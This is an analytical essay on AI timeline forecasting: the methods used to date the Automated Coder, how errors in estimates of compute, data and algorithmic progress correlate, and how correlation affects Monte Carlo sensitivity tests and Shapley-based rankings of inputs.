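The forecasters' favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Its simplest version assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the uplift at AC at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AC would arrive around May 2028. (In the full model the doubling time gets shorter as AC approaches.)

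Another method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters guess what a company's annual revenue would be when it reaches AC, then extend this relationship to find the matching score. The last method is the old one, which uses time horizons.

All three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they "gave basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head, and he took the agreement as some reason to be more confident.

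Agreement among the three methods is some reason for confidence, but the methods are not fully independent. They set the requirement differently, then use the same growth model to turn it into a date. An error in today's growth of effective compute may not matter much, because all three start from trends measured in calendar time, and a faster rate of growth mostly implies a larger requirement. An error about how growth will *change* affects them all. If chip supplies run short sooner than the model assumes, or AI speeds up research more than it assumes, all three dates are wrong in the same direction. The AI Futures Project already had one example, since the projections of compute and staff dated from the previous December and Halstead had since come to expect more investment.

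The three methods also depend on one forecaster's judgment. Nobody has measured the uplift, the revenue or the time horizon that goes with AC, so Kokotajlo had to estimate all three from his own sense of how close AI was. If that sense is too optimistic, it can lower each threshold a little, and the three dates will agree because they share his bias. The forecasters acknowledge that such a bias, perhaps a subconscious one, is possible, and Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's results before he set his uplift values.

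Other people's judgement doesn't fully solve this, because even the forecasters' separate estimates draw on one another. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the part of the uplift above 1 was doubling about every 2 months, or every 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the growth was slower.

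The forecasters' final medians for AC were about two years apart, although they all used the same model and the same three methods. The forecaster seems to have mattered more than the method, so agreement between methods probably doesn't settle the date.

Within three months, METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic had cast doubt on a component all three methods shared, the effect of AI on the pace of research. Lifland and colleagues then tried a wider variety of models, this time to forecast the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher. The filtered runs of the existing model gave February 2027. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing experiments gave July or September 2027, extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and an exponential trend in the speed-up that staff report gave mid-2028.

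These dates span well over a year, partly because several of the simpler models leave out any further speed-up from automation. The dates are a better guide than the August comparison to how much a model's form matters, because they don't all come from the same equations. But one team chose all the models, and most of the evidence behind them comes from a single company.

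## Whether estimates of compute, data and algorithms err independently

Estimates of the effect of compute, the effect of data and the pace of algorithmic progress can err together because forecasters derive them largely from the same records of past AI systems. If forecasters give compute too little credit for past improvements, they will give algorithms too much. These correlated estimation errors exist only in the forecaster's numbers, so correcting them would not change how AI develops.

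Two inputs are causally dependent when a change in one changes the other. If a chip shortage slows the growth of compute, researchers can run fewer experiments, so algorithms probably improve more slowly. This would happen even if the forecaster had measured both past rates perfectly.

These two problems can have opposite effects on a forecast. If a forecaster divides up a known total wrongly, one input is too high and another too low, so much of the error cancels. Causal dependence makes the inputs slow down or speed up together, so their errors can add up.

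### Inferring algorithmic progress from past models

Nobody can measure algorithmic progress directly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, inferred it from the records of hundreds of language models. For each one they needed the year, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training data and the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. They then fitted this equation:

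loss = *L*₀ + *A* / (*N* × *q*_N)^α + *B* / (*D* × *q*_D)^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of data, and *L*₀ is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. The two *q* factors represent improvements in algorithms. They start at 1 in a reference year and grow by a constant percentage every year, so a later model needs less data than an earlier one to get the same benefit. Without these factors, the equation has the same form as DeepMind's 2022 scaling law.

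Ho and colleagues concluded that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, a factor of 2.8 a year. From 2012 to 2023 this adds up to a 22,000-fold gain. The annual estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. Models grew while algorithms improved, so the records contain few comparisons that separate the two effects.

### When labs choose their data to suit their algorithms

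The 2024 equation gives every lab in a given year equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can distort the result, because labs differ and they choose how much compute and data to use after finding out how good their algorithms are. To show the effect, he drops *L*₀ and the term for parameters and takes logarithms:

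log loss = constant − β × log *D* − *c* × years − β × ε

Here *c* is the yearly improvement from better algorithms, and ε is how far one lab's algorithms are ahead of that year's average. The rate of algorithmic progress is *c*/β, the yearly improvement converted into equivalent growth in data. The records don't include ε, so the regression has to leave it out.

Suppose the labs with the best algorithms also train on the most data. Their models do well for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole advantage to data, which makes β too high. Since datasets have also grown over time, the regression then attributes too much of the yearly improvement to data, which makes *c* too low. Both errors make the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. If the labs with the best algorithms use less data than their rivals, both errors reverse and the estimate is too high.

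Whitfill finds it plausible that the quality of a company's algorithms and the amount of data it uses are correlated either positively or negatively. A company that handles huge datasets well is probably good at algorithms too. But a company whose algorithms are far ahead might release the best model on the market after training on a modest amount of data, and would then have little reason to pay for more.

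Whitfill tested how much a correlation between a lab's data and the quality of its algorithms would bias the estimate of algorithmic progress. He used the real dataset sizes and years from the 2024 study but generated the losses himself, assuming a true rate of progress of 45% a year, and ran 1,000 simulations at each level of correlation. The regression's estimate was only 16.5% a year at a correlation of 0.5 and 93% at −0.5. These figures depend on how much the labs' algorithms differ, which Whitfill had to assume, and he warns against taking the exact sizes too seriously.

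The real bias may make algorithmic progress look too fast. In controlled experiments that hold algorithms fixed and vary only data and model size, β is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' regression put it at about 0.04. Dividing by a β nine times too small makes the estimate of algorithmic progress nine times too large, so the halving time would be six years instead of eight months. Whitfill's algebra implies that the same bias would also raise *c*, and the overstatement could be even larger.

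Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. The two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. Using DeepMind's published value of 0.28 would also reduce the overstatement from ninefold to sevenfold.

Anson Ho has since responded to the criticism in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He admits that the assumption that labs have equal algorithms is "clearly false" and calls Whitfill's point potentially devastating. He still thinks algorithms could plausibly improve severalfold a year, partly because different approaches all suggest that progress this fast is possible, although he notes that they share similar weaknesses. His best guess, which includes improvements in the later stages of training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

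### What is left over after compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids some of the selection problem by measuring the effect of compute within families of models that share the same algorithms and data. It combines the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score and assumes that

capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit from more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The researchers took *k* from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. They then calculated how fast *b* had risen among the leading models of all companies.

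| Family used to measure *k* | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Algorithmic progress per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A lower *k* raises the estimate of algorithmic progress in two ways. It attributes more of the yearly rise in capability to algorithms and less to compute. Each extra unit of compute also adds less capability, so matching the algorithms' contribution takes more compute. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their central estimate, using the average *k*, is sixfold progress a year.

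Whitfill and colleagues used nearly the same calculation on METR's time horizons:

algorithmic progress = (growth of the time horizon ÷ benefit from compute) − growth of compute

The formula calculates algorithmic progress by subtracting the growth of compute, with all terms expressed as yearly rates in logarithms. The result was a factor of 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. If someone overestimates the growth of compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, the formula underestimates algorithmic progress by the same amount.

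### Why the errors cancel while trends continue

An error of that kind does not change the forecast date if the forecaster adds the two rates back together, because the total growth of effective compute is still right. An error in the benefit from compute does change the total, but it can also cancel if the forecaster uses the same figure to calculate the training requirement.

Suppose capability rises by 0.6 points a year, a milestone is 1.8 points away, and physical compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Two forecasters disagree about how many points each OOM of effective compute is worth, and each calculates everything else from their own figure.

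| | Each OOM adds 0.5 points | Each OOM adds 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of effective compute | 1.2 OOMs a year | 2 OOMs a year |
| Algorithmic progress (growth left after compute) | 0.5 OOM a year | 1.3 OOMs a year |
| Distance to the milestone | 3.6 OOMs | 6 OOMs |
| Wait if past trends continue | 3 years | 3 years |
| Wait if only the growth of compute halves | 4.2 years | 3.6 years |
| Wait if the growth of both halves | 6 years | 6 years |

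One forecaster thinks algorithms improve threefold a year and the other thinks twentyfold, which is about as far apart as the LLaMA estimates. They still agree that the milestone is three years away because both started from the same trend in capability, so the forecaster who assumes faster growth also assumes that the milestone requires more progress.

The disagreement over how much of past progress came from compute starts to matter when growth in compute slows but algorithmic progress does not. The forecaster who gives compute more of the credit then expects a longer delay. If compute stopped growing altogether, that forecaster would expect a wait of 7.2 years, and the other would expect 4.6 years.

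The errors also stop cancelling if the requirement comes from another source, such as an estimate of the computation in a human brain. If both forecasters put the milestone 12 orders of magnitude away, one would expect it in 10 years and the other in 6. The same problem arises when a forecaster takes compute growth from one study and algorithmic progress from another, because an error in one no longer has a matching error in the other.

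In the last row of the table, algorithmic progress slows along with compute, which adds 3 years to both forecasts. The disagreement about past progress made a difference of at most about half a year when compute growth halved. So whether algorithmic progress depends on compute can matter much more than how much each contributed to past progress.

### Efficiency gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They removed or replaced one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

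Multiplying the separate savings together, including the switch from LSTMs (an older type of network) to Transformers, gives a factor of 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM directly, the saving was only a factor of 7.9. The improvements overlap, so multiplying published gains together overstates the total. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes that the experiments left out, the total factor at this small scale was about 76, far below 22,000.

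Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves and estimated a gap of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and 352-fold for an early Transformer at 2023 levels (1.3 × 10²² FLOP).

The way developers divide compute between a larger model and more data also matters more at scale. An influential 2020 rule favoured larger models, but DeepMind's 2022 paper showed that model size and data should grow equally. Correcting the older rule made little difference in small training runs, but at 2023 scale it brought a 3.7-fold gain. This estimate assumes that developers followed each rule in its time, and for many of the models nobody knows whether they did.

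These two changes and the improvements that help equally at every scale give a reconstructed gain of 3,360-fold. The two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The reconstruction implies progress of 2.1-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

If this is right, part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is a delayed benefit of growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same efficient design. Their efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't improve relative to ordinary Transformers, because the design saves a factor of two at every size. The 63% improvement can continue without new inventions as long as compute keeps growing.

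The compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, so each order of magnitude (OOM) of compute growth came with about 0.35 OOM of apparent algorithmic progress. Halving the growth of compute would also halve the part of algorithmic progress that comes with it.

The experiments were small, though, with at most 29 million parameters in a Transformer, so the results for 2023 depend on extending the curves by several orders of magnitude. The exact totals are also sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve, and researchers have put far less effort into making LSTMs work well at scale than Transformers. The general pattern is more robust than the figure of 352, because the two changes still made up most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction.

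Ho, who calls the extrapolation heroic, also objects in Epoch AI's article that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gains that depend on scale can't explain that improvement, and he thinks better data is a more likely cause. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out newer methods that teach models to reason at length, so its findings may not apply well to current progress.

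### Compute for experiments

Compute can also affect algorithms through the experiments that researchers run, and Whitfill and colleagues built their model of a compute slowdown on this link. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, the product of training compute *C* and algorithmic efficiency *A*. Efficiency improves according to

yearly improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1 − *h*) × *E*^λ

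*E* is the compute used for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and *h* is how quickly new improvements get harder to find. (It has the same role as β in METR's simplified timeline model.) If *E* keeps growing at a steady rate, *A* soon settles into steady growth as well:

growth of *A* = (λ/*h*) × growth of *E*

They also assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of a company's research compute, so *C* and *E* grow at the same rate. The time horizon then grows at

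γ × (1 + λ/*h*) × growth of compute

where γ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. They estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/*h* from other work. Each OOM of extra compute therefore brings almost another OOM through better algorithms, and a forecast that treats the two as separate would miss nearly half the effect of a slowdown.

Everything in the formula is proportional to the growth of compute, so halving that growth halves the growth of the time horizon. OpenAI's projected slowdown therefore leads to the delays of four and seven years for month-long tasks. It delays week-long tasks at 50% reliability by only two years. But Whitfill and colleagues found some weak evidence that extra compute becomes less useful as training runs get larger, and if it does, the delay for week-long tasks also grows to seven years.

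The result doesn't depend much on leaving out human researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues included them and assumed their number kept growing at its usual rate, halving the growth of compute still reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

The evidence supports only part of the model. Whitfill and colleagues found that time horizons rise steadily with training compute within two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with some levelling off at the top. This supports the link between effective compute and the time horizon. But the models in each family share the same algorithms, so the test can't show whether more experiments lead to better algorithms. That second link is an assumption borrowed from the economics of research.

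The model also fits recent history imperfectly. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that progress, as measured by METR, sped up in 2024 and 2025 although spending on compute grew no faster than before. The post attributes this to new methods, such as more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which at the time used only a small fraction of training compute. In a strictly proportional model, the time horizon can't accelerate unless compute does. The model may still be a reasonable guide over many years, but it probably overstates how closely progress depends on compute over one or two.

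### AI's help with research

The slowdown model leaves out any research that AI systems do themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence that this omission matters. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled relative to the period between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on compute, staff and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimated doubling covers only well-defined tasks.

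Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the data included models from other companies. Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The case that research has sped up still seems good, but the 80% figure is much less certain.

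More compute produces more capable AI, which helps improve algorithms faster, and better algorithms make AI more capable still. A forecaster who underestimates the growth of compute will therefore also underestimate future algorithmic progress, even if she measured its past rate perfectly. These two errors add up, unlike errors in dividing the credit for past progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, they will have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. He uses a formula of Ryan Greenblatt's in which

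software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by 46%. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. After accounting for the extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because the company runs experiments on a separate share of its chips.

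The argument is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI also partly caused the progress made with those chips. Whitfill's note describes the same difficulty in older data. A lab chooses one input in response to another, so the two change together and their separate effects are hard to tell apart.

A forecaster needs to separate the contributions of labour and compute only if the two stop growing together, as they would if chips ran short. In Greenblatt's formula, a second doubling of labour with no more compute adds only another 46%, so a forecast that extends the recent acceleration would be too optimistic in that case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration.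 But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how much extra compute that conclusion depends on.

### Where data fits in

Timeline models usually have no input for data, but data still affects their other inputs. The amount of data helps determine training compute, which is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the data. If parameters and data grow in equal proportion, as DeepMind's rule recommends, a tenfold increase in compute takes about 3.2 times as much data. A timeline model in which compute grows a thousandfold therefore implicitly assumes that developers will find about 30 times as much usable text.

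Data quality should be grouped with algorithms, because studies of past models count any improvement that more compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, including improvement from better text. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data is the main source of this progress. He points out that older models were trained mostly on random web pages, whereas recent ones have been trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam questions, much of it designed to raise benchmark scores.

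In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published recipe for building a language model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

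Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding a fixed amount for the text and another for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. Their other figures suggest less independence. If the savings multiplied, changing both at once should save a factor of 44, but the joint improvement they measured was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years. Noise and extrapolation may explain some of the difference, but Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among improvements to the networks themselves.

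It isn't clear that better text matters as much in large models as in small ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has room for only some of what it could usefully learn, while a large one has room for almost all of it. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier work that used 10 to 1,000 times as much compute, in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. Patel and Han also think that many improvements to the recipes did more to make huge training runs possible than to save compute, and their experiment could not measure that.

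Whether data will limit progress separately from compute depends largely on synthetic data, meaning training material that AI systems generate. Most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can improve a fixed archive only so much. If synthetic data works well, companies can use compute to produce data, which will link the two inputs more closely. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, but they have no particular reason to think it fails. They also cite Greenblatt's point that choosing better data is the kind of work AI researchers could automate, since they can train on different selections and compare the results.

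*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research group Forethought, concludes that data shortages would slow a rapid feedback between AI and AI research without stopping it. It considers, among other objections, that AI might need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. The argument is about the future, and there is little direct evidence yet on how well synthetic data replaces real data at the largest scales.

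A forecaster who leaves data out is therefore assuming that its quality will keep improving as it has. In Patel and Han's experiment, better text accounts for about two thirds of the total gain in OOMs. If the same were true of the largest models, and the gains from better text ran out, algorithmic progress would fall from threefold a year (0.48 OOM) to about 1.5-fold (0.16 OOM), even if researchers kept improving everything else as fast as before.

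## What correlation does to a perturbation test

Most Monte Carlo tests draw each input separately, which treats their errors as unrelated. But estimates of compute, algorithms and the training requirement often come from the same records, so their errors are probably correlated. Separate draws then make a forecast look either more or less certain than it is, depending on the direction of the correlation. They can also make the wrong input look most important.

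### How errors add up

When two errors *X* and *Y* add together, the variance of the total is

Var(*X* + *Y*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) + 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Cov is the covariance, which equals the correlation between the errors multiplied by both standard deviations. Correlation runs from −1, when the errors always move in opposite directions, to 1, when they always move together. With more than two errors, each pair adds twice its covariance to the total variance.

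Suppose a model's estimates already have a spread of 2, in whatever unit, and someone adds a new error with a spread of 1.

| Correlation between the errors | Total spread | Change from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.73 | 13% lower |
| 0 | 2.24 | 12% higher |
| 0.5 | 2.65 | 32% higher |
| 1 | 3 | 50% higher |

When errors are independent, only their squares add, so errors of 2 and 1 combine to the square root of 4 + 1, or about 2.24. Adding an error half as large as the existing one therefore increases the spread by about 12%. The 2016 software experiment tested only independent errors.

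At a correlation of 0.5, the same new error adds nearly three times as much to the total spread as it would with no correlation. At −0.5, the total spread falls from 2 to 1.73, because the new error tends to offset the old one. Correcting only the new, smaller error would then make the estimates worse, since the spread would return to 2.

Even a weak correlation matters if there are many inputs. With independent errors, the earlier budget of 16 items was typically wrong by $40,000. If every pair of items has a correlation of 0.3, the typical error rises to about $94,000, because there are 120 pairs and each one adds to the variance.

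### Two growth rates and a requirement

The same rule applies to an AI forecast. Suppose a milestone is 6 OOMs away, and compute and algorithms each add 0.5 OOM a year, so the forecast is 6 years. The forecaster gives each growth rate a standard deviation of 0.15 OOM a year.

If we treat the curve as a straight line near the central estimate, each 0.1 OOM of error in total growth moves the date by 0.6 years. The last column of the table uses the exact formula instead and assumes that the errors are normally distributed.

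| Correlation between the growth rates | Standard deviation of total growth | Standard deviation of the date | Middle 80% of dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.09 OOM a year | 0.6 years | 5.3 to 6.8 years |
| 0 | 0.21 OOM a year | 1.3 years | 4.7 to 8.2 years |
| 0.8 | 0.28 OOM a year | 1.7 years | 4.4 to 9.4 years |

The median is 6 years in every row. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 makes the early end about four months earlier and the late end more than a year later. A forecaster can therefore ignore this correlation when reporting only a median, but not when reporting a 90% date.

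Correlation between the growth rates also changes how much a third input seems to matter. Suppose the training requirement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 OOM (a factor of ten), which would give the date a standard deviation of 1 year if nothing else were uncertain. Adding this error raises the forecast's standard deviation by 16%, from 1.7 to 2.0 years, if the growth rates have a correlation of 0.8, and by 27% if they are independent. If their correlation is −0.8, the standard deviation doubles, from 0.6 to 1.2 years, and the requirement becomes the largest source of uncertainty even though its own error is the same.

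Errors in the requirement can also be correlated with errors in growth, for example when a forecaster infers both from one measured trend. A positive correlation between them reduces the uncertainty in the forecast date. With independent growth rates and a correlation of 0.8 between the requirement and total growth, the standard deviation of the date falls from 1.6 years to less than 0.8.

### A slowdown is different from a wrong estimate

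Suppose compute growth halves, from 0.5 to 0.25 OOM a year. If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, total growth is 0.75 OOM a year and the milestone moves from 6 years away to 8. If algorithmic progress also halves, because researchers have less compute for experiments, total growth is 0.5 OOM a year and the milestone is 12 years away.

Now suppose instead that compute had been growing at only 0.25 OOM a year all along, and the forecaster had measured it wrongly. Her error doesn't change how fast AI systems improved, so algorithms must have contributed more than she thought, perhaps 0.75 OOM a year. Total growth is still 1 OOM a year, and the milestone is still 6 years away.

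The same figure for compute growth can lead to a forecast of 6, 8 or 12 years, depending on why it differs from the original estimate. A correlation coefficient can't represent this. Errors in measuring past growth tend to make the correlation between compute and algorithms negative, while causal dependence makes future changes in their growth positively correlated. If both effects are present in a forecast and cancel out, the overall correlation is zero, and an analyst may conclude that the inputs are independent and expect a slowdown in compute growth to add only 2 years to the forecast.

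Drawing the two growth rates with a positive correlation also captures only part of the effect. At a correlation of 0.8, runs in which compute grows by 0.25 OOM average 0.3 OOM of algorithmic growth and a wait of about 11 years. But correlation doesn't specify which rate affects the other, so the same simulation also implies that compute growth slows almost as much when researchers run out of good ideas. That might happen if investors lost interest, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

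An equation can represent the causal link directly. In METR's eight-parameter model, the rate of software progress is

d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*S* is software efficiency, *L* is human labour, *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and *C* is compute. In the model, less compute directly slows software progress, by an amount that depends on ζ, so there is no need to add a correlation between them. However, METR used a single path for compute, which grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Testing the effect of a wrong compute forecast would require running the model with several paths.

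METR drew its assumptions independently, but α and ζ are still correlated. Thomas Kwa chose one range for their sum, from 0.8 to 1, and another for α's share of that sum, from 0.12 to 0.35. When the share is high, α is larger and ζ is smaller. Whether inputs are independent therefore depends partly on which quantities the forecaster draws.

### Why "share of variance" becomes ambiguous

Correlation also causes trouble for the usual way of ranking inputs. The first-order Sobol' index, introduced earlier, describes what an analyst gains by learning one input alone. The total index is the fraction of the variance that remains, on average, when she has learned every other input:

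total index of *X*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | all inputs except *X*ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

When inputs are independent, the first-order indices add up to at most 100% and the total indices to at least 100%, as *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) explains. The two sums differ only if the effect of some inputs depends on the values of others. When inputs are dependent, an analyst can still calculate the indices, but they are no longer percentages of variance explained, according to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026).

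*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) derives exact formulas for the sum of two correlated inputs that follow bell curves. The table applies them to the earlier example, where the inputs have spreads of 1 and 2.

| Correlation | Input | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Spread of 1 | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |
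| −0.5 | Spread of 2 | 75% | 100% | 87.5% |
| 0 | Spread of 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0 | Spread of 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | Spread of 1 | 57% | 11% | 34% |
| 0.5 | Spread of 2 | 89% | 43% | 66% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the first-order indices add up to 146%. Learning either input also reveals something about the other, so both indices include the shared information. The total indices exclude it, so they add up to only 54%.

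At a correlation of −0.5, learning the smaller input alone removes none of the variance. For every unit the smaller input is above its average, the larger one tends to be one unit below its own, so the expected sum doesn't change. But an analyst who already knows the larger input can remove the remaining 25% of the variance by learning the smaller one. The share of the variance due to the smaller input therefore depends on what the analyst already knows.

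The Shapley effect in the last column is the share of the variance that learning an input removes, averaged over the possible orders of learning. At a correlation of 0.5, learning the smaller input removes 57% of the variance if it comes first and 11% if it comes second, an average of 34%. For the larger input, the figures are 89% and 43%, an average of 66%. The two effects always add up to 100%.

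The method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley showed that only one way of dividing a team's output among its members satisfies four conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole output.
- Members who would add the same amount to every possible group get equal shares.
- A member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If the team does two jobs, each member's share of the combined output is the sum of the shares from each job.

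Art Owen applied the Shapley value to model inputs in 2014, treating the inputs as the team and the variance they explain as the team's output. His analysis covered independent inputs. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Song, Nelson and Staum, 2016) extended it to dependent inputs and named the measure "Shapley effects". The paper also showed with numerical examples that the first-order and total indices can mislead even when an analyst uses both.

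Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, argue that the Shapley value avoids two faults of an earlier approach, which could give an input negative importance and didn't work at all for correlated, normally distributed inputs. Computing the Shapley value exactly can take a long time because its definition involves every possible group of inputs, which means 255 groups for METR's eight parameters and about 8.6 billion for the 33 in the AI Futures Model. Song and colleagues developed a random-sampling method that approximates it in a practical amount of time.

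Shapley effects can assign a share of the output's variance to an input that isn't in the formula, if it is correlated with one that is. Iooss and Prieur show that this share is 32% when the correlation is 0.8 and the two inputs have equal spreads. This makes sense for finding useful information, since measuring the unused input would help to predict the one in the formula, but less sense for finding which input caused an error.

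In the forecast with two equal growth rates, the Shapley effect of compute growth is 50% whatever the correlation. But learning the true growth of compute removes about 90% of the variance in the date if the correlation is 0.8, and only about 10% if it is −0.8. A forecaster deciding whether to pay for better data on compute therefore needs the first-order index, which measures this reduction, rather than the Shapley effect.

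### How cost estimators handle correlation

Cost estimators have long dealt with errors that move together. GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* gives the example of a contractor whose productivity affects several parts of a project. If a simulation draws the cost of each part independently, it will often combine a high cost for one part with a low cost for another, and the two will cancel. But low productivity would raise both. GAO advises estimators never to ignore correlation, because doing so understates the spread of the total cost and gives them false confidence.

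In its drone example, GAO added a correlation of 90% between related parts of the airframe. The median cost rose only from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion. The 80th percentile rose by $24 million, which is less than 1% of the total cost but widened the gap between the median and the 80th percentile by roughly 13%. As in the AI forecast, correlation affects the high and low ends much more than the middle.

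GAO prefers to put the dependence into the model. If an estimator calculates the cost of training staff as a fraction of the cost of hardware, any error in the hardware cost carries over to the training cost. Another method is to sample the underlying risks instead of the costs. In the drone example, there is an 80% chance that materials arrive late or defective. If this happens in a run of the simulation, it raises the cost of every part that depends on those materials, so the estimator doesn't have to guess a correlation for each pair of parts.

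Where neither method works, the estimator has to assign a correlation, often without data. GAO considers a nominal figure better than none. A 2014 handbook from the US Defense Department and NASA recommends 0.3 as a default, while the academic papers it cites suggest 0.25, 0.45 or 0.63.

A default correlation of 0.3 would be a poor choice for AI growth rates. It reflects how the costs of different parts of a project usually rise together. In the forecast with two growth rates, it gives the date a standard deviation of about 1.5 years. If the forecaster had calculated algorithmic progress by subtracting compute from a known total, the real correlation might be −0.8 and the correct standard deviation 0.6 years. Overestimating the spread may suit someone setting a budget, but it makes the requirement look less important than it is.

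### Correlations in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model correlates the parameters that control how quickly AI's coding skill improves with those that control how quickly its research taste improves. If coding skill improves quickly in a simulation, research taste is likely to as well. This mainly affects the later milestones. The time until superintelligence is the time until the Automated Coder plus the time from there to superintelligence. If both times tend to be long in the same simulations, their sum is more uncertain, by the variance rule.

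The December 2025 results with Eli Lifland's inputs show this connection. In 17% of all simulations, once AI had automated all AI research, better research taste alone would make each doubling of the research speed-up take less than about 70% as long as the last. The share is 35% among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. The specified correlations explain only part of the difference, because some parameters affect AI's contribution to research both before and after the superhuman coder arrives.

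Daniel Kokotajlo wasn't sure that an earlier Automated Coder would mean faster progress afterwards. If it arrives late, companies will have built up far more compute, which could make the next stage extremely fast. The lengths of the two stages might then be negatively correlated, and the date of superintelligence would be less uncertain than in the model. There is so little evidence about either stage that even the sign of the correlation can be a matter of judgement.

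The model's equations already link compute to algorithms, and they make the requirement for the Automated Coder rise with the estimated growth of effective compute. If a tester changed the growth rate but kept the old requirement, errors in the two would no longer cancel, and the forecast would seem more sensitive to the growth rate than it is.

### A fair test for an AI timeline model

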